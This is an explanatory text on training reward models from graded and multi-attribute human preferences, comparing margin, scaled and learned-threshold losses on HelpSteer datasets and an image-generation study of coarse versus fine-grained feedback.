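The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss contains only the two rewards, so "slightly better" and "much better" produce the same update. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers still reduce grades to binary choices before training. Two simple changes to the loss keep the grade, written here as $m$, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

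$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

One method of training a reward model on graded preferences, which Meta introduced in *Llama 2* (2023), requires a larger reward difference for a stronger preference. Another method, from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times in the data.

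These losses can lead to quite different rewards. Whitfill and Slocum's two examples were a pair of responses that differ by a spelling mistake and a pair in which one response gives dangerous health advice. Suppose 99% of raters pick the better response in each pair, and everyone grades the first difference as slight and the second as large. The table shows the reward difference each loss would reach with unlimited data for these two pairs and for a third pair on which raters split evenly.

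| Labels | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% pick A, all grades "slightly better" | 4.60 | 5.59 | 4.60 |
| 99% pick A, all grades "much better" | 4.60 | 7.58 | 4.60 |
| Half say A is much better, half say B is slightly better | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Only the margin loss distinguishes the first two pairs. The scaled loss multiplies both sides of the vote by the same number, so the best-fitting difference doesn't change. With limited data, though, the model will fit the second pair more closely. On the third pair, both losses favor the raters who feel more strongly.

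In Meta's tests, the margin made the reward model more accurate on clearly separated pairs, and a larger margin helped further. The larger margin also pushed scores towards two extremes. Wang and colleagues, who estimated preference strength with ten reward models, found that using those estimates as margins also improved accuracy. But Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because the gains diminished as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

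NVIDIA compared the three losses on the same 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. The researchers note that the margin loss penalizes even correct predictions heavily. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher and the rater graded it "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They also expect raters to make more mistakes on slight preferences, to which the scaled loss gives the least weight.

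The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained a policy on the labels directly. With DPO versions of the ordinary, margin and scaled losses, the win rates on Arena-Hard were 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. They describe the scaled version as the best of the three, but the differences are within the margin of error.

### Learning what each grade means

Using fixed values of $m$ makes sense only if "much better" always means the same thing, and the newer NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gives reason to doubt that it does. The most common average grade was near "better", in one direction or the other, for general, science and coding prompts, but near a tie for prompts in languages other than English. Different companies supplied the raters for these two sets of prompts, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained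 its raters to give stronger judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the meaning of the grades from the data. They use a standard statistical model for ordered categories, ordinal regression. Let $s$ be the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second. Six thresholds divide the possible values of $s$ into seven intervals, one for each grade and one in the middle for a tie. (Raters couldn't choose a tie, but the average of several raters' grades can round to zero.) If a grade's interval runs from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

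$$P(\text{grade})=\sigma(b-s)-\sigma(a-s)$$

The lowest interval has no lower limit, so its $\sigma(a-s)$ is 0, and the highest has no upper limit, so its $\sigma(b-s)$ is 1. One way to read the formula is that a rater perceives the true difference plus some random error and reports the interval where the result falls.

The table works this out for invented thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

| Grade | Equal rewards ($s=0$) | First response ahead by 2 ($s=2$) |
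|---|---|---|
| First much better | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| First better | 13.5% | 35.4% |
| First slightly better | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Tie | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| Second slightly better | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| Second better | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| Second much better | 4.7% | 0.7% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded grade. At $s=2$, it is 1.04 if the rater chose "better" for the first response, 1.63 for "slightly better", and 3.07 if the rater slightly preferred the second response. Unlike the margin and scaled losses, this loss can reduce the reward difference between the preferred response and the other one, and only the strongest grade always increases it. With these thresholds, "slightly better" fits best at a difference of 1, so if the model already scores the first response 2 higher, training on that grade shrinks the difference.

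Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together. If the model already puts every pair in the right interval, scaling up all rewards and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss, so they can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the squared thresholds, $\lambda\lVert\zeta\rVert^2$, to prevent this. Without it, the thresholds grew throughout training.

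The best version uses the same thresholds in both directions, so "much better" means the same thing whichever response it describes. The researchers take this as evidence that people's preferences are symmetric. However, the order of the responses is largely arbitrary in this data, so we would expect symmetry unless raters favored one position.

### How much the learned thresholds help

The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested the trained models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and dataset. The soft-label method is label smoothing with less smoothing for stronger grades.

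| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.754 | 0.628 |
| Scaled | 0.768 | 0.620 |
| Soft labels | 0.738 | 0.599 |
| Learned symmetric thresholds | 0.785 | 0.638 |

Learned thresholds gave the best result in 7 of the 12 tests, with an average lead of 1 to 2 points over the closest competing method. Each result comes from a single training run, so a lead of this size could easily be due to chance. The main comparison also leaves out the ordinary loss, so it doesn't show how much the grades contribute.

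Afsharrad and colleagues compare the ordinary loss with learned thresholds on one model's mistakes. With the ordinary loss, the model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs and scored the wrong response 3.83 higher on average. With learned thresholds, it misranked 282 pairs, with an average lead of 0.50. The drop in mistakes is good evidence for using grades. The smaller lead is harder to interpret, because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the rewards small, while the ordinary loss has no such limit. Dividing each lead by the typical reward difference would have made the two models comparable.

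The method can also predict a grade. On 448 HelpSteer2 pairs, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one step 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to the other reward models after training, the best of those models was within one step on less than half the pairs. These models are a weak baseline, though, because always predicting a tie would be within one step about 55% of the time, given the distribution of grades in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

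### Noise in the grades

To test how well the method tolerates errors, Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted some of the HelpSteer2 grades and retrained the model. They moved grades up or down one step at random in one test and replaced grades with random ones in the other. The table shows the average RewardBench score.

| Share of grades changed | Moved one step | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
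| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The researchers call the one-step changes "systematic shift noise" and say the thresholds absorb systematic bias. But each change is equally likely to go up or down, so the errors mostly cancel. A one-step change also never reverses a preference, and at most turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The score is higher with every grade moved than with 75% moved, which suggests that individual runs differ by a few points.

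Replacing grades at random is a harder test, but not every replacement reverses a preference. Of the seven possible grades, three still favor the right response and one is a tie, so replacing half the grades reverses only about 21% of preferences. At that level, the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, in line with the modest losses other researchers found at flip rates below 30%.

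Neither test includes a bias that raters share, and learned thresholds can't reveal such a bias. The researchers also didn't run the other losses on the corrupted grades, so the tests don't show that learned thresholds tolerate noise better than a margin or the ordinary loss.

### Why one grade may not be enough

A grade records how strongly a rater preferred one response, but it still combines everything the rater cared about. When collecting the coding data for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA asked raters with software engineering experience to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgments picked the correct program in 54.8% of pairs on JudgeBench, barely better than guessing. One trained only on the science and mathematics data did so in 66.7%. The coding part of JudgeBench is small, but Wang and colleagues suggest, plausibly,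 that the coding-trained model did worse because the benchmark tests only correctness.

Reward models trained on the same dataset also learned to prefer longer answers, even though its more than 6,400 raters had relevant skills and could search the web. The model trained on the English data preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. The drop was much smaller for the model trained on the multilingual data, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

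If raters score correctness and length separately, a developer can decide how much each should count. Raters for *HelpSteer2* scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people scored each response, compared with one in the original HelpSteer, and two more joined if the first three were more than 2 points apart on helpfulness. Each rater scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, to keep the scores consistent.

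The table shows agreement between raters, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, and how closely each score tracks helpfulness.

| Quality | Agreement at first | Agreement after filtering | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
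| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Agreement on coherence is low partly because most responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so raters had few differences to agree on. Correctness scores follow helpfulness scores so closely that collecting both adds little information.

The verbosity score is more useful here because it is almost unrelated to helpfulness in this data, so a reward model can learn that a response is long without learning that it is good. A developer can then treat length as a preference rather than a sign of quality. The SteerLM method trains the policy to write responses with requested scores. Wang and colleagues requested 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but only 2 on complexity and verbosity, because requesting 4 on everything gave worse answers.

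### Ratings compared with preferences

A model trained on ratings predicts the scores directly, usually by minimizing the squared error. The scores have a fixed meaning, so a 4 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. Bradley–Terry rewards can't be compared across prompts in this way.

Raters' preferences and ratings in HelpSteer2 mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference grade and the difference in helpfulness scores. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one response. A preference can therefore capture a difference too small to show on a five-point scale.

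Because the same raters gave both kinds of label for the same responses, NVIDIA could compare the two fairly. On RewardBench, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and the one trained on graded preferences with the scaled loss scored 92.7, so the format made little difference. Training on ratings first and preferences second gave 93.7, which suggests that each kind of label carries some information the other lacks. The researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, so small differences deserve little weight.

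Raters also wrote down why they preferred a response, but training a model to write such reasons did not help. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that a model trained to give reasons before choosing scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained to name the better response without a reason scored 90.0.

### Who sets the weights

Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so someone has to combine the scores. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues used

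$$0.65\times\text{helpfulness}+0.8\times\text{correctness}+0.45\times\text{coherence}$$

and ignored complexity and verbosity. Suppose a rater who knows the Suez date gives "1869" scores of 3, 4 and 4, and gives the paragraph 1, 1 and 4. The totals are 6.95 and 3.25, and the correct answer wins easily. A rater who doesn't know the date might give the paragraph 4 on all three, for a total of 7.6, and the false answer wins. Separate scores don't supply a missing fact.

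The researchers chose these weights because they best separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones on RewardBench. *HelpSteer2-Preference* went further by trying all of the roughly four million combinations of weights for the five scores, with each weight ranging from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Even with this search, the five-score model reached only 92.4, slightly below the 93.0 from helpfulness alone.

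Weights chosen this way reflect the judgments in the benchmark, and GPT-4 supplied some of those for RewardBench's hardest chat questions. The weights also impose one balance on all users. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead sets a variety of targets for the HelpSteer2 scores and measures how well a model can adapt to each one. Separate scores can be useful for this even if they don't improve the average prediction.

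### When separate scores made predictions worse

The main evidence against separate scores comes from image generation. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) expected detailed feedback to help most when there were few examples. They used about 5,000 images generated by DALL-E and Stable Diffusion from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve as a phone background, a T-shirt design or a picture for a presentation. The researchers averaged these ratings into one overall score, then reduced that score to good or bad.

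They compared two kinds of reward model. The coarse model learned to predict the overall score directly from numerical summaries of the image and prompt. The fine-grained model worked in two stages:

1. A network of the same design predicted up to twelve attributes. Eight described the image (distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing and funny). Four described whether it matched the objects, actions, properties and relationships in the prompt.
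2. A simple weighted sum turned the predicted attributes into an overall score. Training chose the weights that best matched people's overall ratings, so no developer had to set them.

The researchers assumed that each attribute label costs as much as an overall rating. For the same budget, the coarse model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the fine-grained model did. It also did better with the same number of images, even though the fine-grained model then had more labels to learn from. Using both groups of attributes worked better than using only the image-quality attributes, but still did not match the coarse model.

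People did not share this preference for newly generated images. The researchers picked 194 pairs on which the two reward models clearly disagreed and asked three people about each. These raters chose the coarse model's favorite 25.6% of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. The coarse model's advantage may therefore be limited to images and ratings like those it trained on.

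### Why the extra detail failed

The experiment is limited because no person scored the attributes. PaLI, a Google vision-language model, judged image quality, and an automatic question-answering method checked how well each image matched its prompt. If these judgments differ from people's, the fine-grained model learned the wrong attributes. Collins and colleagues give this as one possible explanation for the result. They also suggest that averaging ratings for three different uses may have hidden what people wanted, that the two-stage model may have been too simple, or that the detail may have had no value for this task.

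In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that labelled images as good or not based on PaLI's scores for photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A fine-grained model trained on these three attributes beat the coarse model. Adding the other image attributes made little difference, but training on only those other attributes made the results much worse.

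The two-stage design can therefore work when the attributes are complete and correctly labeled, so its simplicity probably doesn't fully explain why the first experiment failed. But the test strongly favors the fine-grained model, because the researchers built the rule from the same scores the model learned to predict. The test also can't show whether the earlier failure came from PaLI misjudging the attributes or from people caring about something else.

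Missing attributes are also a problem for the two-stage design, because the final score depends only on the predicted attributes. If people like an image for its composition and no attribute covers composition, the model can't use it. The coarse model can use anything in the image summary. Missing attributes are less of a problem for HelpSteer2's five-score model, because overall helpfulness is one of its scores. That model used human scores instead of PaLI's and still did slightly worse than helpfulness alone, so poor automatic labels are probably not the only reason extra attributes can fail to help.

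### What the detail costs

The assumption that every judgment takes equal time turned out to be wrong. When people compared pairs of images, an overall judgment took 52.7 seconds on average. Judging distortion took 56.1 seconds, but the other seven attributes took only 13 to 24 seconds each. Judging all eight took 186 seconds, which is 3.5 times as long as one overall judgment rather than the assumed eight times. A fair comparison would therefore give the fine-grained model more examples. That wouldn't reverse the first result, because the coarse model also won when both models had the same number of images.

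Many of the attribute judgments contained little information. In 98.6% of comparisons, people were unsure which image was funnier, and in 83.2% they were unsure which was more disturbing. A developer who pays for labels on eight attributes may get only two or three useful ones, and can find out which with a small trial.

Grading the preference gives more benefit for the effort, since the rater has already compared the responses and only has to choose from more options. None of these studies measured the extra time, but it is probably small. The benefit is also modest, and Meta's experience suggests that it shrinks as the dataset grows.

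The same money could buy more overall judgments instead. If random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, using 186 seconds for overall judgments rather than attribute scores cuts that error by nearly half. Attribute scores are worth collecting only if they help more than this, which is difficult when they mostly repeat the overall judgment, as correctness does in HelpSteer2.

Collecting more overall judgments can't separate length from quality, though, or show how to serve a user who wants shorter answers. Attribute scores are worth paying for here if raters can judge the attributes reliably. For correctness, that usually means also paying raters for the time to check facts.
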